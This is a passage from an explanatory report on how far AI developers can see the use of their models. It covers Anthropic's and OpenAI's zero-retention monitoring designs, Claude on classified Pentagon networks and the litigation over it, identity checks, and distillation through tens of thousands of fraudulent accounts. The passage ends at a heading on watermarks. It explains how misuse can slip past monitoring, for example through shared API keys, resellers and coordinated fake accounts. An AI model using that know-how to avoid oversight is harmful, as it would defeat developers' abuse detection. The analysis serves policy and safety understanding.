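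EFS was not ready, however, so Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later on Fable 5.2. The offer covers customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default minimum for every Mythos and Fable model, and the temporary offer does not include Mythos, so headlines about Anthropic dropping its requirement went too far.

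Customers can now use both systems, with conditions. OpenAI's documentation lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up their own storage. EFS entered public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported that EFS works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and will come to Microsoft's Foundry later.

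### Two designs compared

Before EFS, the industry analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia summarized the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the details of the case and the developer to hold only the alert. With EFS, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

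| | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | The customer's own storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's infrastructure | The customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, in the design OpenAI previewed | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What the system reads | Related requests and responses | A rolling window of requests and responses |
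| Who receives the alert | The customer gets the full alert | The customer |
| What the developer learns | The alert's category and severity | Unclear for alerts about patterns |

The last row is the hardest to fill in for Anthropic. In its announcement, Anthropic says that flags go straight to the customer without its staff needing to review them, but it doesn't say whether it receives a copy of the flag or a reduced version like OpenAI's. Either would be useful, since Anthropic can hardly suspend an account over a pattern it doesn't know about.

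The flags arrive as what Anthropic calls Safety Cases. These contain no prompts or responses, so the customer's security team has to look up the text in the customer's own storage. The team can feed the cases into the software it already uses to track security alerts. The customer now has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The customer also pays its cloud company for the storage, though Anthropic charges nothing for EFS.

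Customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are three separate choices in EFS. A customer could presumably choose customer-held storage and still let Anthropic's reviewers help with flagged cases. A small firm without a security team might well prefer that.

### Software that reads what staff cannot

Both companies emphasise that their employees can't see the text, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* stresses that their software can. Wherever the text is stored, a program that the developer wrote has to decrypt and read it to find a pattern. A customer therefore needs some assurance that this program sends back only a label.

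Contracts and access logs can provide some of that assurance, and hardware may provide more. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, discusses two relevant techniques. One is confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The other is remote attestation, in which the processor computes and signs a hash of the program, a short code that changes if the program does. The customer's system compares this hash with that of the program the customer agreed to and releases the decryption key only if the two match.

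Tetali lists software updates among the open problems. Every improved classifier has a new hash, so customers must either inspect the new program or trust the developer's account of what has changed. A developer will not want many outsiders studying exactly how it detects misuse. A matching hash also proves only that the agreed program is running, so attestation won't help if that program reveals too much.

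According to the same DeepLearning.AI analysis, by early September neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its criteria for calling something unsafe. OpenAI had promised its white paper but not yet released it. Even with a white paper explaining the design, customers would still need someone to check that the running system matches it.

### What a developer can do with a label

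Suppose OpenAI receives an alert that labels activity on the software firm's account as a high-severity cyberattack. One of the firm's programmers may have been testing the app for security holes. A thief may have the firm's API key. An agent may have broken into a database it had no permission to open, or the classifier may have made a mistake. A label contains far less information than the full text of tool calls, and even with that text, Anthropic could not always tell security tests from data theft in its study of agents.

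A developer can still use labels statistically. Forty alerts in one night are stronger evidence of misuse than one alert in a year, and alerts about hacking are less surprising from a security company than from a firm that writes refund letters. The developer can also ask the customer what happened, or suspend the account and wait for an appeal. OpenAI encourages customers to attach a separate identifier to each of their users. For models with strong hacking abilities, it can then suspend one user instead of the whole organisation.

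When most alerts are wrong, most suspensions based on them fall on innocent users. In the earlier example of a hundred malicious conversations in a hundred million, only one flag in 13 was correct even after two good checks in a row. A reviewer who had the text could read 13 conversations in about an hour. Without the text, the developer has to cut off 12 innocent users to stop one attacker, or ask all the customers concerned and decide whether to believe their answers. A customer can share text to support an appeal, but it chooses what to share.

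A developer that sees only labels also has difficulty finding out how good its classifiers are. Anthropic looked at real conversations and learned that its classifiers were flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. If only a customer's security team sees a false alarm like this, the developer depends on that team to report it. Missed attacks are harder to discover because they produce no label, so nobody has a reason to look. Anthropic has also ruled out training its models or classifiers on text covered by EFS, so new attack techniques in that text will not improve the next version.

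An attack spread across several customers may be the hardest to detect. Anthropic could in principle use its 30-day logs to compare traffic from any two accounts. But if each company's text is stored separately under its own key, the monitor may be able to read each company's traffic without being able to compare the two. The developer might then have only two similar labels from the same week as evidence.

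How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. If a thief has stolen the firm's key, the firm is best placed to act on the alert, because it knows which employee had the key and can cancel it at once. If an employee is misusing the model, the firm's security team can check evidence the developer never had, such as building records or email. But if the firm itself is responsible, it receives the full alert, and OpenAI has only the category and severity.

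### Privacy against safety

The strongest reason for ZDR is that nobody can steal or demand text that was never stored. In *The New York Times*' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI said that the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never kept their data. EFS and Private Safety Processing give up some of this protection because they keep the text in the customer's storage for a while. Neither company has said whether someone suing the developer could obtain it from there.

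Most flagged text will probably come from innocent users, which strengthens the case for privacy. At a law firm, the flagged text might include a client's confession. Many of the regulated businesses that Anthropic consulted accepted that a person should review flags, but wanted the reviewer to be one of their own employees, with the training and clearance to see the material.

Anthropic needed ten days to work out the extent of the Chinese espionage campaign in 2025, and it could not have done much of that work if it had discarded each request after answering it. In its threat report of September 2026, it described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent assigned attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. These cases show that serious attacks can form patterns across requests, but not how many attacks come from ZDR customers,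 who have passed an approval process and are probably much less likely than the average user to be criminals.

Anthropic's decisions suggest that the risk from such customers is tolerable, at least for a few months. In August it called log retention essential, but within weeks it let eligible businesses use the same class of model without having their logs retained. It relied on real-time classifiers and its power to withdraw the offer for protection. Commercial pressure surely played a part, but the choice would have been strange if Anthropic had expected serious attacks from those businesses.

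The trade-off seems reasonable for a bank with its own security staff and a few thousand known employees, but less so for companies that resell access to people they barely know. Anthropic has allowed some products built on Claude to extend the temporary ZDR option to their own business customers. If the customer-service app were one of these products, the clerk whose request was flagged would be two companies away from Anthropic, and the software firm in between might not have kept the text either.

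## What can a developer see when another company runs its closed model?

A developer can keep a model's weights secret without running the model itself. It may license a copy to a cloud company or supply one for a government's own network, and then whoever operates the machines holds the logs. Even when requests reach the developer's servers, they may come through an app maker that knows far more about who sent them.

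### Cloud hosts, app makers and contractors

When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, its prompts go to a copy of the model on Amazon's servers, and Anthropic does not need to see them. In its 2025 Bedrock documentation, Amazon stated that model makers had no access to customers' prompts and responses, and that its own automated systems looked for abuse. Microsoft similarly said that OpenAI did not receive prompts sent to OpenAI's models on the Azure cloud, and that Microsoft monitored for abuse itself, sometimes with human reviewers. Google is an intermediary when it offers Claude on Google Cloud, but it both develops and hosts the Gemini models it offers there.

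Terms can differ between models on the same platform, as they did under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. Even when the host keeps text, the developer can't use it unless the host lets the developer see it.

Without such access, the developer probably knows little beyond roughly how much customers use its model, which it learns because the host owes it money for that use. The host has to catch misuse, though it may know less than the developer about how attackers get around the model's safeguards. An attacker banned by the developer can also try the same model through a cloud company that doesn't know about the ban.

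The problem is different when an app maker calls the developer's API. The developer receives every prompt but can't tell which of the app's customers sent it. Suppose a firm sells a research app to 500 organisations and sends all their requests under one API key. Each organisation makes about 100 requests a day, so the developer receives about 50,000. One customer then starts compiling files on people who attended a protest. It sends 1,000 extra requests a day, each asking the app to summarise one person's public posts and list their employer, home town and friends. The app's total traffic rises by 2%, which nobody is likely to notice. If the customer had its own account with the developer, the developer would have seen its traffic rise from 100 requests a day to 1,100.

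Reading the prompts might not help much. A recruiter checking a candidate could send the same request, and the app would add the same standing instructions to it. The customer's project is mass surveillance because one organisation is doing this to thousands of people, and no single prompt contains that fact. The app maker could attach an identifier for each end user so that the developer could group the requests, but the developer still wouldn't know who the customer was or what the files were for.

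A contractor builds the model into a client's system. If that system calls the developer's API, the developer sees about as much as it would with an app maker. If the model runs on the client's own network, or in a cloud sealed off from the internet, the developer may see nothing. The US military used Claude this way.

### Claude on classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that Claude was available for classified work through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Palantir builds data-analysis software for governments and businesses.

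A lawsuit later produced an unusually detailed account of what Anthropic could see. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov included a safeguard that recorded a risk score for prompts. This gave the network some telemetry, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts. The safeguard also could not block anything.

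The Pentagon's platform partners accepted a looser version of Anthropic's ordinary usage policy for the military's use of Claude. By January 2026, this version allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

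In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official objected that the two categories had large grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier.

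### The raid in Venezuela

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Albergotti reported that Claude, running through Palantir's platform, appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the operation, but thought it had played no meaningful role in the capture. Language models usually made up only 10% to 20% of the custom applications Palantir built.

What happened next is disputed. The official who spoke to Axios said an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid had involved Claude, and that the question implied disapproval. In Albergotti's account, the subject came up during a regular check-in between the companies, and the Palantir executive thought the Anthropic official disapproved and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account false. It said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific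 operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond routine conversations on strictly technical matters.

The court records only partly resolve this. The California court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive had questioned Claude's ability to do the work, the legality or morality of using it, or something else. Neither side disputes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested in a related case that there had been a misunderstanding. But according to press reports that Anthropic itself submitted, the company had raised concerns with Palantir. Some conversation about the operation probably took place, but it is unclear what the Anthropic executive meant.

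If the official's version is right, Anthropic had to ask Palantir because it could not look up the answer itself. A Pentagon memo later cited, as one reason for acting against Anthropic, that the company's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. A developer without logs depends on asking the company that runs its model, and this episode gives other military suppliers a reason not to ask.

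### What Anthropic told the court

On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of its technology. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

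Anthropic said in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22 with the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that once Claude was running in a classified Pentagon environment, the company could not access the model, see what the military did with it, switch it off or change its behaviour. Miller and Swift (2026), in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, summarised the filing with the phrase "kill switch", which most headlines used. Bot Mutiny reported that the appeals court later quoted Anthropic as denying that it had any "back door or remote 'kill switch'".

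Anthropic's claim is fairly convincing, at least for the arrangements it described. The company had an obvious motive for making it, since the Pentagon had accused it of being able to interfere with military operations. But the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems and were well placed to find any hidden connection. The California court found that the government had offered no evidence of one and had backed away from the accusation.

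This also makes it harder to accept an Anthropic spokesperson's statement to Axios in February that the government, including the Pentagon, was using Claude "in line with our Usage Policy". Anthropic could not have checked that from its own records. It may have been relying on what customers had agreed to or had told it about their work.

Anthropic did have influence before each model went into use. It could not patch Claude like ordinary software; a new model had to replace the old one completely. Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new model before approving it, partly with prompts that resembled real work. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, but it responded to the Pentagon's feedback. A developer can learn from such feedback that a model handles a certain kind of document badly, but not what the customer later does with those documents.

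### Two rulings

The government's argument changed during the cases. In the March memo, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* (Whitford, 2026) reported that by May the government was relying on how opaque AI models are, how quickly they change, and a breakdown of trust. At a hearing that month, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

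On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model. The government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, deciding that a supplier could be a supply chain risk without any bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that this depended on a broad reading of the word "manipulate". Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not change the outcome, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and the Pentagon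 would need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deceptive sabotage, not for a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The courts did disagree about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

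Neither ruling is necessarily final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

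A developer that can't observe how a client uses its model can still train the model to refuse certain requests. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon feared running into similar limits in the middle of an operation, and the D.C. Circuit accepted a developer's power to build them in as a reason to exclude that developer.

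### What rival developers accepted

In February 2026 the Pentagon was using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI only on unclassified systems, and all three companies had agreed to lift the guardrails that applied to ordinary users. The Pentagon wanted them to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes" in classified work too. The official who spoke to Axios claimed one company had agreed and the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

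OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the California court quoted. Amodei had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. But a safety layer might block a prohibited request without OpenAI learning of it, just as Claude Gov scored prompts without Anthropic seeing the scores. OpenAI would learn how the model was used only if it received the safety layer's results or its staff had access to them.

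The contractor may not want to police the client either. According to Albergotti, Palantir does not, as a matter of principle, try to control how the US government uses its technology. A developer that relies on such a company to report violations should not expect many reports.

### Contracts, audits and cleared staff

A developer can still learn about uses through its contracts, because a customer that wants to do something prohibited may ask for an exception. Albergotti described how contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies had asked Anthropic for permission to use its tools for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic declined. Such requests can alert a developer to a proposed use in advance, whereas logs only record prompts already sent.

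Michael said that Anthropic had proposed a similar arrangement in December 2025, in which the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. The Pentagon saw this as giving a supplier an approval role in military operations. Anthropic would also have learned about some of the most sensitive uses of Claude. But a customer that intends to break the rules won't call, so a developer that grants exceptions this way learns mostly about the plans of customers who take the contract seriously.

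A contract could also require the client to keep records and let an auditor inspect them. Suppose an auditor with a security clearance picks 300 prompts at random from a million on a classified network, and none breaks the rules. The auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the million do, but that could still be thousands of prompts. If one prohibited operation involved 50 prompts, the sample would have only about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. Starting with the prompts that had the highest risk scores would probably work better, but it would depend on how good the scores were and whether the client had handed over complete records.

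Anthropic already had people who could have done such work. It told the appeals court that the Pentagon had granted Top Secret clearances to its facilities and staff after an 18-month vetting process. Yet the company still could not see how the military used Claude. A clearance allows the government to show someone a secret but doesn't oblige it to. Even if a contract guaranteed access to the records, cleared employees could not describe what they had read to uncleared colleagues. The company's leaders might hear only whether the reviewers were satisfied.

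Some of what a developer wants to know isn't in the prompts. Whether a strike counts as lethal autonomous warfare depends on whether a person decided to fire, and the model's records may not show that decision. An auditor would have to inspect the weapon system and how its operators used it, or rely on the military's account. If Anthropic had concluded that the Pentagon was breaking the agreement, it could have gone to court or withheld the next version of Claude, but the copy already on the network would have kept running.

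## Can a developer know who its users are?

The logs of the model that writes refund letters show the customer as an account. The developer may know only the account owner's email address and payment card, although it can ask for more. OpenAI and Anthropic now put some users through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which take their name and much of their procedure from banking.

### From an email address to a stated purpose

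| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Someone can read that inbox | Who they are, and how many other inboxes they have |
| Phone number | Someone can receive messages at that number | Whether the number is really theirs |
| Payment card | The card issuer accepted the charge | Whether the cardholder agreed to it |
| Government ID and selfie | Someone who resembles the photo holds a document that looks genuine | Who they work for, and who else uses the account |
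| Company records and ownership | A registered company exists and has certain owners on paper | Who controls it in practice, and what its staff and customers do |
| Stated purpose | The applicant has a plausible reason for wanting access | What they do once they have it |

Email, phone and card checks are easy to pass, and a person who wants many accounts can pass them many times. The checks are still useful because they leave records that can link accounts. If 200 accounts use the same card, they probably belong to one customer.

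A government ID is harder to obtain in quantity, and it ties the account to someone the police could find. But it may not show what a developer needs to know, such as the user's nationality. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Checking everyone's ID beforehand might not have been enough, since Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually don't show nationality. Both models have since become available again.

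Companies are harder to assign to a country than people because a company can have its registered office in one country and its owners in another. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, but its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that companies from restricted regions still got access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. As RTÉ reported, Anthropic therefore barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions.

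Suppose a holding company owns 60% of an app maker in Singapore, and a Chinese group owns 80% of the holding company. Multiplying the two shares gives the group 48% of the app maker, which is just under the limit. But the group has a majority of votes at the holding company, which has a majority at the app maker. Anthropic would have to find out about both shareholdings, which many countries' company registers don't show, and then decide whether to multiply the shares or go by voting control.

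### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025, requiring a government ID for access to some advanced models, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes separate business and identity checks. For the business check, a customer gives its legal name and address and may have to supply a tax number, official documents and a description of its activities or intended use. OpenAI may compare these with public records. For the identity check, one person photographs a physical ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

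The analyst Avivah Litan pointed out in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) that OpenAI's process verified organisations, not their individual users. If the software firm used OpenAI's models, one of its directors might have to show a passport, but nobody would check the identity of the clerk at the energy supplier, who may not know which company's model writes the letters.

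Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar procedure, with a photo ID and possibly a live selfie for individuals, and a registration number for organisations. Anthropic asks for this only in some cases, such as when a user wants certain capabilities or during what it calls routine platform integrity checks. According to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for ID, and makes no exceptions when it does.

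Both companies screen users more closely for their most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to partners it has approved. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now branded Daybreak, gives members models that refuse fewer requests about computer security. The programme began in February 2026 with automated ID checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants also go through know-your-customer (KYC) checks and that OpenAI considers signals such as the health of their device. On OpenAI's intake form, companies describe their professional use case and how they plan to benefit from the programme.

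The current tiers are Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue members get fewer refusals from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for anyone without Red. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval and a network address on OpenAI's allowlist. If the customer has zero data retention, OpenAI also requires Private Safety Processing. So even with this much vetting, OpenAI still considers monitoring necessary.

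The vetting itself can fail. OpenAI recently found a technical fault in its verification process, which had presumably let some people in without a proper check. It called this its own error, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and invited their owners to reapply.

OpenAI announced a similar programme for biology alongside GPT-5 in August 2025, offering a less restricted model to vetted customers in areas such as biodefence. Biologists may be easier to vet than security testers, because a laboratory usually has a building, a safety officer and a funder, while a legitimate security tester may have only a laptop and a website.

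### After the check

Daybreak members may use the models only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI can check a member's passport, but permission to test is normally in a contract between the tester and a client. A tester who had permission to attack a hospital's website in March may no longer have it in June, but could send the same prompts in both months. The developer would have verified the tester's identity but still not know whether the tester was committing a crime.

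Customers can also lose control of their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen API key against other organisations for about three weeks. Any checks the key's owner had passed did not prevent this.

To prevent account theft, OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to use a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login credential nobody can copy off it. The ID check connects a person to an account once, and the key protects the account at each later login. Since October 2026, members without a key lose access. This should prevent most account theft, but it can't stop members from misusing the model or logging in for someone else.

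A customer may also resell access. The developer then has an accurate record of the reseller's identity and no record of anyone else's.

### Identifiers for other companies' users

Legitimate app makers create the same gap, but the end-user identifiers that OpenAI encourages can partly close it. OpenAI advises app makers to produce each identifier by hashing a username or email address. The same address always gives the same hash, but nobody can recover the address from the hash. The developer can then tell that 300 requests came from one person without learning who that person is.

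Hashing gives limited privacy, because anyone with a list of the energy supplier's staff can hash each address and look for a match. An app maker can prevent that by adding a secret piece of text to every address before hashing it. But then a person who uses two apps has an unrelated identifier on each, so a developer that suspends them on one app will not recognise them on the other.

The research app's customers all shared an API key. With an identifier for each customer, the developer could have noticed the jump in one customer's traffic. But the developer has to trust the app maker to assign identifiers honestly, which is reasonable for an established software firm and much less so for an anonymous reseller.

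### Twenty-four thousand accounts

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely do it with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

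These accounts had passed whatever checks Anthropic applied at sign-up. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which one busy programmer could easily produce. Usage varied a lot, since Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts and so must have sent thousands of requests through each. Even so, a reviewer who examined many of these accounts individually would have had little reason to close them.

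Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts with each other. In the DeepSeek case, groups of accounts had identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Anthropic then used network addresses and request metadata (data about a request other than its text) to link each campaign to a company. It says it traced some of the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, so traffic analysis seems to have identified people whom the account checks had missed. But by then the accounts had been in use, and the companies already had many of the answers they wanted.

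None of the three companies had responded publicly or answered press enquiries when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. That summer, China's Ministry of Commerce said that later American accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model "lack any actual evidence". *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry denied the distillation but also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries.

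Anthropic's claim that the accounts were fraudulent is quite strong, because it held the account records. Outsiders can't easily check its attribution to particular companies, because the underlying data is private. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the case to argue for export controls on chips. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month. That supports the accusation, but OpenAI is also a competitor. A later US investigation also covered Alibaba and several other Chinese companies. It isn't fully independent confirmation either, because OpenAI and Anthropic had strongly supported it, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

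After the February discovery, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had used most, but the reported numbers still grew. In June, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used roughly 25,000 accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude*. By September, the figure was over 151 million between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

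At that peak, accounts averaged around 850 exchanges each that day, more than the February accounts averaged in total. Anthropic may simply have become better at finding and counting such traffic. But if the attribution is right, tighter account checks did not keep out a determined and well-funded customer.

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent some of their own customers' conversations to Claude. It counted almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. If this is true, these customers were using Claude without knowing it, and an ID check on the account holder would not have identified them.

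Anthropic may now also demand ID when traffic suggests that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. This is probably better than demanding ID from everyone at sign-up, because the traffic analysis narrows the search and most innocent people it flags can clear themselves in a few minutes.

### What a cloud company would know

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented machines has no account with the developer, though they may have filled in a form to get the weights. They do have an account with a cloud company, so governments have considered requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are.

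In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. The cloud companies would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order behind the identity checks.

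Trump also rescinded a broader Biden-era framework on Chinese access to AI cloud computing and model weights, a few days before it was due to take effect. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a bill that would broaden export controls and fill the gap. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. A chip maker would then know more about where its chips were, but not who was using them or for what.

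A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and who paid. From this it can estimate the largest training run the customer could have carried out. Suppose someone rents 1,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice:

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁴ operations.

The order that Trump revoked had set an interim reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times higher. Fine-tuning a small model on eight of these chips for a day takes less than 3 × 10²⁰ operations, under 1/300,000 of that threshold. A reporting rule for giant training runs would therefore miss almost everything that people do with models after release. The proposed identity checks would have been more useful because they would also have covered the foreign customer with eight chips.

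A cloud company that only rents out machines would not normally know which model a customer is running or what the customer asks it. A developer with a hosted model receives the prompts but can't see the rest of the customer's computing. In a distillation case, the model's developer might hold the questions and answers while a cloud company holds records of the training that followed. Neither set of records would prove much alone. Anthropic has started sharing technical indicators with cloud companies and other AI developers, which could help them match the two sets of records.

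### The cost of checking

Sam Altman said in April 2025 that about 800 million people used OpenAI's systems. If OpenAI required ID from all of them and wrongly rejected a hypothetical 1%, eight million people would be shut out. A solo developer reported one such error in *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, after using a Taiwanese ID card, written in Chinese, to verify an account with an English name. The system reported a mismatch and would not let the developer try again with a passport. OpenAI's help pages state that nobody can manually override a verification result, though people who fail keep the access they already had.

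Other people can't pass an identity check because they have no acceptable ID or live somewhere the developer doesn't support. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened the access routes meant for students, security researchers and start-ups, who often have less paperwork than a bank and less time to deal with a failed check.

Verification also creates a store of sensitive data. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a company called Persona to collect the images. Anthropic says it can view users' IDs and selfies on Persona's platform but does not copy or store them itself, or use them to train its models. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, the process also collects facial geometry, which counts as biometric data. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users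 feared their data might be used for other purposes despite Anthropic's assurances.

Theft is a more concrete worry than training, and people can't replace their faces as they can a stolen password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a company that handled its customer support.

Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous. A researcher who tests a model's safeguards may not want the company to know who is criticizing it. A dissident may be asking about a subject that is illegal to discuss in their country. Some people in China reach Claude and ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and if Anthropic detects this, it may demand the identity document they have most reason to withhold. Anthropic says it discloses identity data outside the verification process only in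 response to valid legal demands, but a dissident can't know in advance what those demands will be. A dissident may be safer running an open-weight model on a laptop, but anyone Anthropic has banned can do the same.

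## Can watermarks show where a model's output goes?

The developer's logs and identity checks can't show where the clerk's refund letter goes after it leaves the developer's servers, whether to a customer, a website or another company's training data. But the developer can watermark the letter by slightly steering the model's choice of words, so that software can later recognise the pattern.

### Watermarks, metadata and guesswork

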